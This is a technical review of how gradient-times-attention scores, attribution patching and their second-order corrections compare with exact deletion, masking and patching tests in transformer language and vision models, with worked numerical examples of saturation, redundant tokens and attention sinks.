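Plain attention and attention multiplied by the length of the value vector did worst. Neither score can be negative, so both are wrong whenever their top token counts against the prediction. Multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the violations and, in some special cases, passed the test. The 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues also did well despite discarding negative scores. The test is lenient towards such a method because it checks only the top token, which a positive score marks as helpful, and not whether the method missed a harmful one.

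Liu and colleagues found that four common measures of faithfulness, including a rank correlation and the area under a deletion curve, did not detect these violations. In one image model, attention weights often correlated well with the size of each region's effect, yet removing the top 10% of regions made the model more confident.

### Removing heads and image patches

Hao and colleagues tested their averaged-gradient variant by pruning whole heads in BERT. They scored each head by its strongest edge, averaged over 200 examples, and removed the lowest-scoring heads first. On MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, BERT was still about 60% accurate with only a tenth of its heads left. Pruning by the Taylor estimate of Michel, Levy and Neubig left it at about 40%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

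The two methods differ in how they compute the gradient and in how they pool the edges. Taking the maximum prevents edges of opposite sign from cancelling, so pooling could account for some of the gap. Hao and colleagues also compared their scores with each head's average attention weight, which is a much weaker baseline. Every row of attention weights sums to 1, so for a text of n tokens the average over a full attention matrix is 1/n for every head and can't be used to rank heads by importance.

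Su and Luo tested the signed BiCAM score by replacing 196 image patches with zeros one at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and recording the area under each curve. If the ranking is good, the first curve falls quickly and the second slowly, so they used the difference between the areas as their measure. On ImageNet, the difference was 0.382 for BiCAM, 0.369 for AG-CAM and 0.269 for attention rollout. AG-CAM also weights attention by gradients but gives only positive scores.

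BiCAM's advantage over AG-CAM on ImageNet came entirely from the low end of the ranking. When the lowest-scoring patches were removed first, BiCAM had the better area, at 0.548 against 0.530. A signed score has an advantage at that end because it ranks patches that count against the class below neutral ones. When the highest-scoring patches were removed first, AG-CAM was slightly better, at 0.161 against 0.165, so the two methods were about equally good at finding the most important patches. On VOC and COCO pictures with two classes of object, BiCAM was better at both ends, with a larger lead at the high end.

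Su and Luo also compared sums over different numbers of layers, which is relevant to how many layers a ranking should include. On VOC, summing over all 12 layers scored 0.475, compared with 0.463 for the last eight, 0.457 for the last four and 0.350 for the last layer alone. They chose eight layers because the resulting maps matched labelled objects best, although all 12 did better on patch removal.

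### A comparison on 1,000 sentence pairs

More recently, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) compared the score with plain attention and gradient × input in *Reading Why*. They used e-SNLI, a task in which a model classifies whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained three small transformers, each with two layers of two heads, and deleted words from the same 1,000 test pairs.

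The first model is an ordinary transformer with softmax attention. The second, the Born Transformer, is designed for optical and quantum hardware and computes its attention weights from squared overlaps of queries and keys. The third, a polynomial transformer, is similar to the second but without the hardware constraints. Within each layer, the attention × gradient score follows the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, but it sums the results over layers and reading positions instead of propagating them, giving one number per word.

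The table shows how often deleting the top-ranked word changed the model's answer. Higher values are better. Deleting a random word changed the answer in 5–6% of pairs.

| Ranking | Softmax transformer | Born Transformer | Polynomial transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 31% | 24% |
| Attention × gradient | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| Gradient × input | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Leave-one-out | 55% | 53% | 54% |

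Attention × gradient beat plain attention by 6 to 9 points in all three models. It did worse than gradient × input in the Born and polynomial transformers but beat it by 26 points in the softmax transformer. Most language models use softmax attention, so the softmax result is the most relevant to them. The other two results show that the order of the methods can depend on the architecture.

Tongloy and colleagues' analysis of the Born Transformer suggests why gradient × input works well there. If the denominators that normalise its values are held fixed, the model's output grows roughly as a high power of the size of the input. For such a function, ranking words by the slope at the actual input gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the slope averaged over the path from a blank input. A softmax transformer doesn't have this property.

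When the score is used as a filter, the bottom of the ranking matters as much as the top. In the softmax transformer, deleting the five lowest-ranked words changed the answer in 3.6% of pairs for attention × gradient and 5.2% for attention, compared with about 20% for deleting five random words. Gradient × input did worse than random, at 28.9%, so many of the words it ranked lowest were influential.

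In about 55% of pairs, there was at least one token whose deletion changed the softmax transformer's answer. Leave-one-out found nearly all of these pairs, while the top-ranked token from attention × gradient found the equivalent of 72% of them. The median pair has 23 tokens, so leave-one-out typically takes only about 23 extra forward passes. On inputs this short, running the exact test makes more sense than estimating its result.

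The margins have 95% intervals of about ±2 points when only the sentence pairs vary, and ±3 to ±5 points when the three training runs of each model vary too.

Tongloy and colleagues also compared the rankings with words that people had highlighted as reasons for the answer. In the softmax transformer, 55% of the top words by attention × gradient were highlighted, more than for any other ranking computed from that model. Ranking the last tokens first reached 59%, because people mostly highlight words late in the second sentence. But deleting the last token changed the answer in only 6–8% of pairs, so agreement with human highlights is poor evidence that a score reflects what the model used.

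### When the way of removing changes the result

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted patches. They ranked patches of breast MRI scans with several methods and removed them in order from the inputs of a vision transformer that classified each scan as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They filled the removed patches with black, white or the darkest value in the image, or masked them inside the transformer's attention.

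The table gives the area under the curve of the model's confidence, so lower values are better. Gradient Attention Rollout weights attention maps by their gradients and combines them across layers.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| *Grad-SAM* | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
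| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

*Grad-SAM* was only 0.003 better than random with black patches, well within the margin of error, but 0.100 better with attention masking. The black patches had values far outside those in the scans, and blacking out patches in any order lowered the model's confidence quickly, so a good ranking could do little better than a random one. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also swapped ranks depending on how patches were removed, although the differences between them were small.

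Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without adding strange pixel values. Masking cuts the patch off from the whole transformer, so it still tests whole tokens rather than single edges.

The second problem they found with comparing gradient methods to plain attention is that only the gradient methods explain a chosen class. They removed this class information by using absolute gradients and averaging each method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, this raised the area for Gradient Attention Rollout from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as the 0.407 for attention in the last layer, so its whole advantage came from the class information. That advantage is legitimate when the goal is to explain a particular answer, but it doesn't mean the method is better at finding patches that matter in general.

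*Grad-SAM* did no better than last-layer attention (0.412 against 0.407), even though it uses class information. It did worse when the researchers restored patches to an empty image in order of importance. Combining layers may therefore matter as much as including gradients, despite the theoretical objections to multiplying gradient-weighted maps. The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them, so these results need repeating on a stronger model.

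A random baseline revealed a different problem in a test on language models. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses a variant of the gradient-times-weight score to explain each word that a Llama or Mistral model generates. It multiplies the slope g · v for each earlier token by the similarity of query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The paper uses this rescaled similarity instead of the softmax weight because softmax weights concentrate on a few tokens. It compares the score with eight others, but not with the plain gradient-times-weight product, so the comparison can't show whether the rescaling helped.

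Their test randomly sets the input vectors of some tokens to zero. In one version, tokens with high scores are more likely to be kept, and the output should stay close to the original. In the other, they are more likely to be zeroed, and the output should change a lot. Huang and Chan adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same average share of tokens. The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher values are better in every row.

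| Model and test | *Grad-ELLM* | Random scores | Attention | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, important tokens stay | 0.401 | 0.379 | 0.278 | 0.339 |
| Llama, important tokens go | 1.115 | 1.078 | 0.430 | 0.974 |
| Mistral, important tokens stay | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.307 | 0.348 |
| Mistral, important tokens go | 0.491 | 0.548 | 0.354 | 0.405 |

*Grad-ELLM* came first in three of the four tests and lost to random scores in the other. Random scores also beat every established method in three of the tests. Since random scores contain no information about the text, these measures must depend heavily on something other than how a method ranks the tokens, perhaps on how evenly it spreads its scores. Huang and Chan suggest instead that Mistral relies less on a few key tokens, which makes random removal more disruptive. They also say that the measures assess whether scores work well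 as probabilities of importance more than whether the ranking is right, and that *Grad-ELLM* may do less well on ordinary deletion curves.

Values above 1 on the second measure are another warning sign. This measure divides the change in the output by the change from zeroing the entire input, so a value above 1 means that removing some tokens disturbed the model more than removing all of them. On Llama's yes/no questions, *Grad-ELLM* scored 2.46 and random scoring got 2.38, and these large values dominate the averages. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for ranking tokens in a language model, and it did not test single edges.

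### Single edges in current language models

A direct test would compute the product of gradient and weight for every edge in a current language model, mask or zero a sample of edges one at a time, and correlate the scores with the measured effects. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, although a wider search might. The sampling plan described earlier would make the experiment practical. Hao and colleagues earlier examined how much the edges of their attribution trees contribute to predictions, but they used BERT and averaged gradients.

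The closest recent test of a first-order score, in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), uses a different kind of edge. These edges link features, which are patterns that a separate network learns to extract from a language model's activations. The study estimated the strength of each link from gradients, then changed the source feature and measured the effect. Across 300 conversations, the test covered the 40 links with the highest estimates in each graph. The predicted direction was right for nearly all of them on average, and for at least 95% in every graph. The predicted and measured sizes also agreed substantially. The test doesn't show how many important links the method missed, because it covered only those with the highest estimates.

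*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) sampled across the range of scores in five language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, its attention scores had an average rank correlation of between 0.72 and 0.86 with knockout effects. The study removed whole components, so these correlations can't be applied to links between individual tokens.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) removed individual attention edges. Cutting a selected set of four reduced the effect being studied by 0.532 on the study's scale, or about two thirds, while cutting only the strongest of the four reduced it by 0.212. The selected set was unusually strong compared with 1,000 random sets of four from the same 32 candidates. This comparison supports the choice of those four edges as a group, but it doesn't test whether a gradient-times-weight score would have ranked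 them correctly.

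## Errors from treating the network as a straight line

A gradient-times-weight score takes the slope of the loss at an edge's current weight and extends it in a straight line to a weight of zero. The true loss can curve as the weight falls to zero, which makes the estimate too small or too large. Most measurements of this error come from attribution patching, which applies the same kind of estimate to whole attention heads, neurons and links between components. These measurements don't show how large the error is for single attention edges, but they help explain its causes and what reduces it.

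### An edge on a curve

Suppose the loss depends on one attention weight a as

L(a) = (1 − a)²

and the weight is 0.9. The loss is then 0.01 and its slope is −2 × 0.1 = −0.2. The score is 0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18, so zeroing the edge should raise the loss by 0.18. But the loss at a = 0 is 1, so the true rise is 0.99, more than five times the estimate.

The estimate is poor because the curve is almost flat near its minimum, a problem known as saturation. At a = 1 the slope, and therefore the score, would be zero, although zeroing the edge would raise the loss by 1. An edge with a constant slope and a true effect of 0.3 would rank above it.

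Cross-entropy loss saturates when the model is confident. Suppose the correct token leads its only competitor by a margin of 6 logits, and one edge supplies 5 of them. Zeroing the edge raises the loss by 0.311, but the slope at a margin of 6 predicts a rise of only 0.012. The estimate is exact if the gradient is taken of the margin instead of the loss and the rest of the network responds linearly to the edge.

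### The same estimate with a different end point

Attribution patching extends the earlier formula for replacing an attention weight to any internal value a and its new value a′:

ΔL ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

For a vector, such as a head's output, the product is a dot product. When an attention weight becomes 0, the product is the gradient-times-weight score with its sign reversed. The post *Attribution Patching* calls this case attention attribution.

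The error also depends on the end point, because the first term the estimate omits grows with the square of the change. In the earlier example, the weight on the name fell from 0.67 to 0.60 when "Maria" replaced "Anna". Zeroing the weight changes it almost ten times as much. If the curvature stays the same, the missing term is about 92 times as large, and almost ten times as large relative to the estimate. Patching between two similar prompts can therefore make gradient-times-weight scores look more accurate than they are.

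The post compares estimates with exact patching in GPT-2 Small, on prompts where the model has to choose the correct one of two names. The estimates were good for heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but bad for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward layer. One reason is that each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. A small change to the stream hardly affects this rescaling, but replacing the whole stream affects it much more. Zeroing an edge changes only one head's contribution at one position, so it is usually a small change.

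According to the post, attention weights that start close to 0 or 1 can also distort an edge's score through a later head. Suppose a layer 20 head has a weight of 0.999 on "Anna" and 0.001 on "Tom", and an edge in layer 10 adds 7 to the pre-softmax score of "Anna". The slope of the softmax at this point is about 0.001, so the gradient estimate is that removing the edge lowers the weight on "Anna" by 0.007. Removing it actually lowers the weight by about 0.52, to 0.48, so the estimate for this route is about 75 times too small. Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* partly to correct errors of this kind.

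### Inaccurate estimates, accurate circuits

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the estimate to look for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. Their edges link one component to a later one, such as a head in layer 3 to a head in layer 7, and don't distinguish between tokens. They scored every edge, kept those with the largest absolute scores, and compared the result with previously published circuits for three tasks. They mainly compared the method with ACDC, which patches edges one after another and removes those with little effect. Attribution patching recovered the published circuits better on two of the tasks, with far less compute.

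Its individual estimates were much less impressive. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found an R² of only 0.27 between attribution patching and activation patching, so a straight line fitted to the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. The line's slope was 0.531, so the estimates were typically about twice as large as the measured effects. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off as the value moved towards its replacement, so the gradient at the start overestimated the full effect.

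A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model has 100 links and only four matter. Their true effects are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and their estimates are 4.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The other 96 have true effects and estimates of zero. R² is only 0.28, mainly because one estimate is ten times too large, and the estimates rank the four links in reverse order. But all four still rank above the other 96, so a researcher who keeps the top four recovers the whole circuit.

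Saha Roy's study of diagnosis codes shows a similar pattern. It used gradient estimates to rank heads by their effect on the model's choice between two similar codes. Replacing the outputs of the top eight heads with their averages removed a median of 63% of the model's margin, while doing the same to eight random heads removed almost none. But exact tests of the 56 heads selected using these estimates changed the order at the top, so the gradient had identified an influential group without ranking its members correctly.

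Recovering a published circuit is also an imperfect test, because the published circuit may be incomplete. Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC on the links that attribution patching kept, which supports using the estimate as a filter before exact tests.

The method fails completely when the target is KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is zero in the unmodified run and can't be negative, so the unmodified run is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Every edge then gets a score of zero, whatever its real effect. Using a logit difference as the target avoids this problem.

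### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. If δ is the change in the component's activation, the true effect of a patch is

effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient of the target and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the activation. The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second measures how the target curves in the direction of the change. The remainder is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where L₃ limits how quickly the Hessian changes along the way.

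For the loss (1 − a)², the second derivative is 2 everywhere and δ is −0.9, so the middle term is ½ × 0.81 × 2 = 0.81. Adding it to 0.18 gives 0.99, the exact answer, because a quadratic loss has no remainder.

Zhang and Wang found that a component's local curvature, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function, doesn't predict the curvature of the full network. Across three families of models, the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the local curvature had errors above 750%, much worse than making no correction.

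Zeroing an attention edge involves no local curvature at all. It changes the head's output by exactly −A_ij v_j, so the second-order term is

½ A_ij² v_jᵀ H_i v_j

where H_i is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i. All the curvature comes from later layers and the choice of target.

This formula also suggests how results for heads carry over to edges. Suppose ten edges each supply an identical tenth of a head's output. Each edge has a tenth of the head's first-order estimate but only a hundredth of its second-order term, so the omitted second-order term is ten times smaller relative to the estimate. An edge that supplies nearly all of the head's output has nearly the same relative error as the head. Such edges are likely to rank near the top, so errors measured on heads are a fair guide to the errors for top-ranked edges and probably overstate them for most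 others. The exceptions are saturated edges, whose slope can be close to zero even though removing them has a large effect.

Changing the target removes only part of the curvature. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, Zhang and Wang measured an error of 40.9% with log-probability as the target, 38.9% with a logit difference and 33.3% with a single logit.

### Adding the second-order term

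The correction requires only the product of the Hessian with δ, not the full Hessian, which is too large to store. A second backward pass can compute this Hessian-vector product by taking the gradient of g · δ. The corrected estimate is g · δ + ½ δᵀ(Hδ).

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide δ into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each one:

Σ_k [ g_k · δ/K + δᵀH_kδ / (2K²) ]

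This reduces the upper limit on the remainder by a factor of K².

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on attention heads with three kinds of prompt. The model had to choose the correct one of two names, give a year later than a given year, or supply the next word of a factual statement. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. Integrated gradients, in the last column, averages the slope over ten points between the old and new values. A dash means that they considered it to require too much computation to run.

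| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |
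| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |

Five steps remove more than 80% of the error in the first three rows, but most of the error remains on the factual prompts. Curvature alone probably doesn't explain what remains, because averaging the slope over enough points should bring the estimate arbitrarily close to the true effect. On the names task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. An error that doesn't shrink with more points suggests another cause, such as a mismatch between the change the experiment made and the one the gradient estimated.

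Typical heads had much smaller errors than the most important ones. The median relative error over all heads was 4–7% in four models, and about 1% after a one-step correction. In the tests closest to zeroing an edge, which replaced the values with zeros, the median error was 9–19% before correction and 2–5% after it. On the names task in GPT-2, the uncorrected error was 13.2% with zeros and 4.9% with values from another prompt, as we would expect because zero is farther from the original values. In Pythia-410M, the error was smaller with zeros (9.4%) than with values from another prompt (13.3%).

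The one-step correction more than doubled the error on the names task in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes so large that the second-order formula no longer holds. Suppose a harmful edge lowers the correct token's margin by 8 logits, leaving the token level with its only competitor. The loss is 0.69, and zeroing the edge lowers it almost to zero. The slope alone predicts an impossible fall of 4. Adding the second-order term of +8 turns this into a rise of 4, which has the wrong sign. Dividing the change into five steps and applying the corrected formula at each one gives a fall of 0.59, close to the true fall of 0.69.

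The one-step correction made the estimated sizes more accurate but barely changed the overall ranking. Kendall's τ between the uncorrected estimates and exact patching ranged from 0.35, for names in Pythia-410M, to 0.72, for facts in Gemma-2-2B, and the correction changed it by at most 0.015. The Gemma result shows that a ranking can agree fairly well with patching even when the sizes of the largest effects are badly wrong.

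The correction matters more for components near a cut-off. In GPT-2, one head in layer 4 detects repeated words, which helps the model rule out the name that has appeared twice. Its measured effect was 0.765, the 7th largest among the 144 heads. Its attribution patching estimate was only 0.174, which ranked 27th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 would have missed it. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

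### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A high value means the estimate is unreliable, despite the measure's name. The value is 0.81 / 0.18 = 4.5 for the loss (1 − a)², and it was 1.32 for the underrated GPT-2 head.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging those above 0.3 to find estimates with relative errors over 50%. They flagged 40% of all components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged components were actually bad. At those rates, out of every 1,000 components, the score would flag 400, about 144 of them bad, and miss about 18 bad ones. That is reasonable if the next step is an exact test. In a broader test, the score separated good estimates from bad ones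 much better after they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

One proposal is to compute the correction only for flagged components, which on GPT-2 reportedly gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute. But the reliability score already contains the second-order term, so computing the score also computes the one-step correction. The flag makes more sense as a way to choose which edges to test exactly.

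### Averaging the slope

For zeroing, integrated gradients uses the average slope between the current weight and zero. If only one edge changes, this is exact:

effect of zeroing = −A ∫₀¹ L′(tA) dt

where L′ is the slope of the loss and t runs from 0 to 1. For the loss (1 − a)², the slope goes steadily from −2 at a = 0 to −0.2 at a = 0.9, so its average is −1.1. Multiplying by −0.9 gives the true change of 0.99.

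Kapishnikov (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, writes that integrated gradients avoids the saturation problem, but that gradients gathered along the path can add noise to explanations of images.

Compute is a bigger obstacle, because each point on the path takes a forward and a backward pass. Ten points for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that a single task would take 25 days on one GPU. Patching every head to measure the exact effects takes only 1,024 forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, as *Attribution Patching* assumes, the approximation uses about 30 times as much compute as patching.

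The second-order correction has the same problem if each edge gets its own Hessian-vector product. Even if the edges share the forward pass and the first backward pass, each needs a separate second backward pass, which takes longer than zeroing the edge and running the model.

Both methods save compute only when they process many edges together. Hao and colleagues scale all the weights in a layer together, and Zhang and Wang describe computing the second-order terms of all components in two backward passes. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, versus 0.8 seconds for the uncorrected estimates. But the results then include interactions between components.

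Suppose two edges have weights a = b = 0.45 and the loss is (1 − a − b)². The table compares predictions for zeroing the first edge alone.

| Method | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient times weight | 0.09 |
| With the edge's own second-order term | 0.29 |
| With one Hessian-vector product for both edges | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, scaling both edges together | 0.50 |
| True effect | 0.29 |

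Zeroing both edges raises the loss by 0.99, and the shared calculations assign half of that to each edge. This is a sensible way to divide a joint effect, but it overstates the effect of zeroing either edge alone. The shared estimates can still improve a ranking, because a saturated edge no longer scores near zero. Their accuracy for single edges needs a separate check, even if corrections computed one component at a time give good results.

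### Correcting estimates with a few exact tests

Exact tests of some components can also reveal errors in the estimates for others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors for many components on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. They rank the components by the size of their estimates, test a small sample from every part of the ranking, and add the median error to all untested estimates. They use their remaining exact tests on the components with the largest estimates.

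Suppose the errors in the sample are 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.4. The median, 0.002, is a reasonable correction for a typical component. The mean is about 0.08, almost entirely because of the component with an error of 0.4, and using it as the correction would make most estimates worse.

With 256 exact tests per layer, this method lowered the average error for neurons by 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B and 14–18% in the larger Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same time only to test the largest estimates. The sample had to represent all the neurons, because the correction made the average error worse in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates.

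The median correction improves the sizes of the estimates more than their order. Adding the same number to every untested estimate leaves their signed ranking unchanged, and both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Attention edges would probably need several corrections instead of one, because their weights range from nearly 1 to nearly 0. An offset that suits an edge with weight 0.3 could be far larger than the effect of an edge with weight 0.00001. The sampling plan described earlier already tests edges from every band of the ranking, so it could supply a median error for each band without additional tests.

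Zhang and colleagues also looked for errors that recur across prompts. They measured the exact effects of attention heads on some prompts, calculated each head's average error, and added it to the head's average estimate on new prompts. On factual statements, this lowered the error of the averages by 75–79% in two Qwen models. But it raised the error by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B and brought no clear improvement on a grammar task. The failure may be due to biased sampling. The method tested each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and errors on those prompts may differ from the head's usual error.

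As an alternative, they estimated the second-order terms of all components together, giving each component's change a random sign. Over many random draws, the interactions cancel on average and leave each component's own curvature. This reduced the error on factual statements by 46%, less than the exact tests did, but it also helped on the names task, where the exact tests had done harm. Strong interactions make these estimates noisy, and a prompt with half a billion edges has many more possible interactions than a model with a thousand heads.

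The cross-prompt method corrects each head separately, so it can change the ranking, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear improvement in identifying the heads with the largest average effects. Applying the method to attention edges would also require the same edge to have the same role in every prompt. This is realistic for a fixed template, such as sentences that differ only in their names, but ordinary texts have no matching positions from which to learn an edge's usual error.

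## Redundant tokens, attention sinks and unused edges

As the masking formula showed, a gradient-times-weight score can disagree with an intervention even when the loss is linear in the attention weights. The disagreement is largest when two tokens carry the same information, when a token takes up attention without contributing anything, or when an edge has almost no weight on the prompt being studied. The loss is linear in the examples below, so curvature in the later network does not cause any of the disagreement.

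The slopes before and after the softmax behave differently in these cases. If G_j is the slope after the softmax and Ḡ is its attention-weighted average, the slope before the softmax is A_j (G_j − Ḡ), as given earlier. The gradient-times-weight score uses the slope after the softmax. Queries, keys and everything earlier in the network that affects them receive their gradients through the slope before it.

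### Two tokens with the same information

Suppose a prompt mentions Anna twice, and a head at "thanked" reads the name from both places. It gives a weight of 0.45 to each mention and the remaining 0.10 to a comma.

| Edge from | Weight | Slope after softmax | Score | Slope before softmax | Change in loss after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "Anna" | 0.45 | −2 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| Second "Anna" | 0.45 | −2 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
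| Comma | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.20 |

Masking the first "Anna" has little effect because the weight on the second rises from 0.45 to 0.82. When both are masked, the head can attend only to the comma, and the loss rises by 1.8, more than five times the sum of the separate effects. Zeroing avoids this problem, raising the loss by 0.9 for either mention and by 1.8 for both, as the scores predict.

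Here the single-edge knockout is the misleading measure. It ranks the comma first by effect size, although the comma contributes nothing to the prediction. A researcher who used the scores to choose candidates and then masked them one at a time would probably discard both edges that carried the name. The slope before the softmax also ranks the comma first.

The two scores add up to the effect of masking both mentions only because the comma's slope is zero. If that slope were +1, masking both would raise the loss by 2.7, but the scores would still predict 1.8. If it were −2, the head would contribute the same amount wherever it attended, so masking both would change nothing. Each "Anna" score would be −0.9 in all three cases, so the score alone can't show whether the model needs the name.

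An edge with a large score but a small slope before the softmax may have a substitute in the same row. To find out, the researcher can group it with other edges in that row that have similar slopes after the softmax, estimate each group's joint effect with the group version of the masking formula, and test the groups with large estimates by masking their edges together.

Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, call this effect attention self-repair and found it in every input they examined. They took the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by gradient times weight, and counted a case when at least two positions in the row had weights above 0.01 and the slopes of all such positions were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. They found 65 to 1,200 cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently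 had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

The count depends heavily on those thresholds, which Edin and colleagues chose only to get a set of cases to plot. The count would leave out the example above, because the comma has a weight over 0.01 and a different slope. In the first version of the paper, they also measured the effects with the slopes held fixed, as in the examples here. Holding them fixed isolates the softmax's effect but doesn't show how much the model's actual output would change.

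### Attention sinks

Many heads in language models put most of their attention on one token, often the first in the prompt, even when that token has little to do with the prediction. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token has useful information, the head keeps its output small by attending to a token with a small value vector.

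Suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.8 and two other tokens 0.1 each.

| Edge from | Weight | Slope after softmax | Score | Slope before softmax | Change in loss after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Helpful token | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| Harmful token | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.21 |

The sink has the lowest score, but masking it has the largest effect. Masking it raises the attention weight on each of the other two tokens from 0.1 to 0.5. The harmful token has the steeper slope, so the loss also rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

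The score of zero is correct for tracing where the information in a prediction came from. The knockout is misleading for that purpose, because the whole increase of 0.4 comes from the other two tokens. But a researcher who wants to know whether the model relies on the sink to keep this head's output small should use the knockout, since the score misses that dependence. The slope before the softmax reflects the dependence, but its value of −0.08 is the smallest of the three. To estimate the effect of masking, we have to divide this slope by 1 − A_j, which is only 0.2 for the sink.

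When a sink has attention weight A and a slope of zero, masking it changes the loss by A / (1 − A) times the total score of the other edges. This factor is 4 for a weight of 0.8 and 99 for a weight of 0.99. Masking a strong sink can multiply a head's output a hundredfold, which the model would probably never encounter in normal use, so a large effect from masking is weak evidence about the sink's role on ordinary prompts.

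A sink also makes zeroing and masking agree better for the other edges in its row. When we mask the helpful token, eight ninths of its attention goes to the sink, where it has no effect. Masking therefore raises the loss by 0.12, close to the 0.10 from zeroing. For the harmful token, the loss falls by 0.21 with masking and 0.20 with zeroing. In heads with a strong, empty sink, the plain score estimates the effects of both interventions well for every edge except the sink's own.

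Some sinks contribute to the output. In the robot-control model that Zheng and colleagues studied, zeroing the start token's value vector changed the planned actions far more than masking the token did. Zeroing a value vector has the same effect as zeroing all the edges from that token, so these edges must have contributed to the actions. A program that filters out the first token by default would remove such edges from the ranking. Checking the slope is safer, since a sink with a weight of 0.8 and a slope of −0.5 has a score of −0.4 and is worth testing.

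### Edges with almost no weight

Now suppose a head at "thanked" gives "Anna" a weight of 0.999 and "Tom" 0.001, with slopes of −1 and 3. The edge from "Tom" scores 0.003. Zeroing it lowers the loss by 0.003 and masking it by 0.004, so the edge hardly matters here by any of the three measures.

The same edge could matter a great deal on another prompt. If we replaced the key at "Tom" with its value from a prompt where the head attends to that position, the edge's weight might rise to 0.9. The loss would then rise from −0.996 to 2.6, and this increase of 3.6 is about 1,200 times the edge's score. Removing the edge can't reveal this, because the edge contributes almost nothing on the original prompt.

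A score near zero is therefore correct about the prompt but misleading about what the model can do. The slope after the softmax is more informative here because it equals 3 whatever the weight is, while the score and the slope before the softmax both shrink with the weight. Ranking edges by the slope after the softmax alone would find those that would matter if they received attention. But most edges in a long prompt have weights close to zero, and many may never receive attention on any realistic input, so the list would be full of irrelevant candidates. Comparing weights with those on a second prompt narrows the list to edges whose weights change.

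### Saturation in the softmax

Attribution patching can estimate the effect of swapping in a key or query from another prompt, but it performs badly on examples like this one. When only one key changes, the attention weight A on its position is a sigmoid function of that position's score before the softmax. The slope of this function is A(1 − A), so it is almost flat when A is near 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues identified this saturation as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components.

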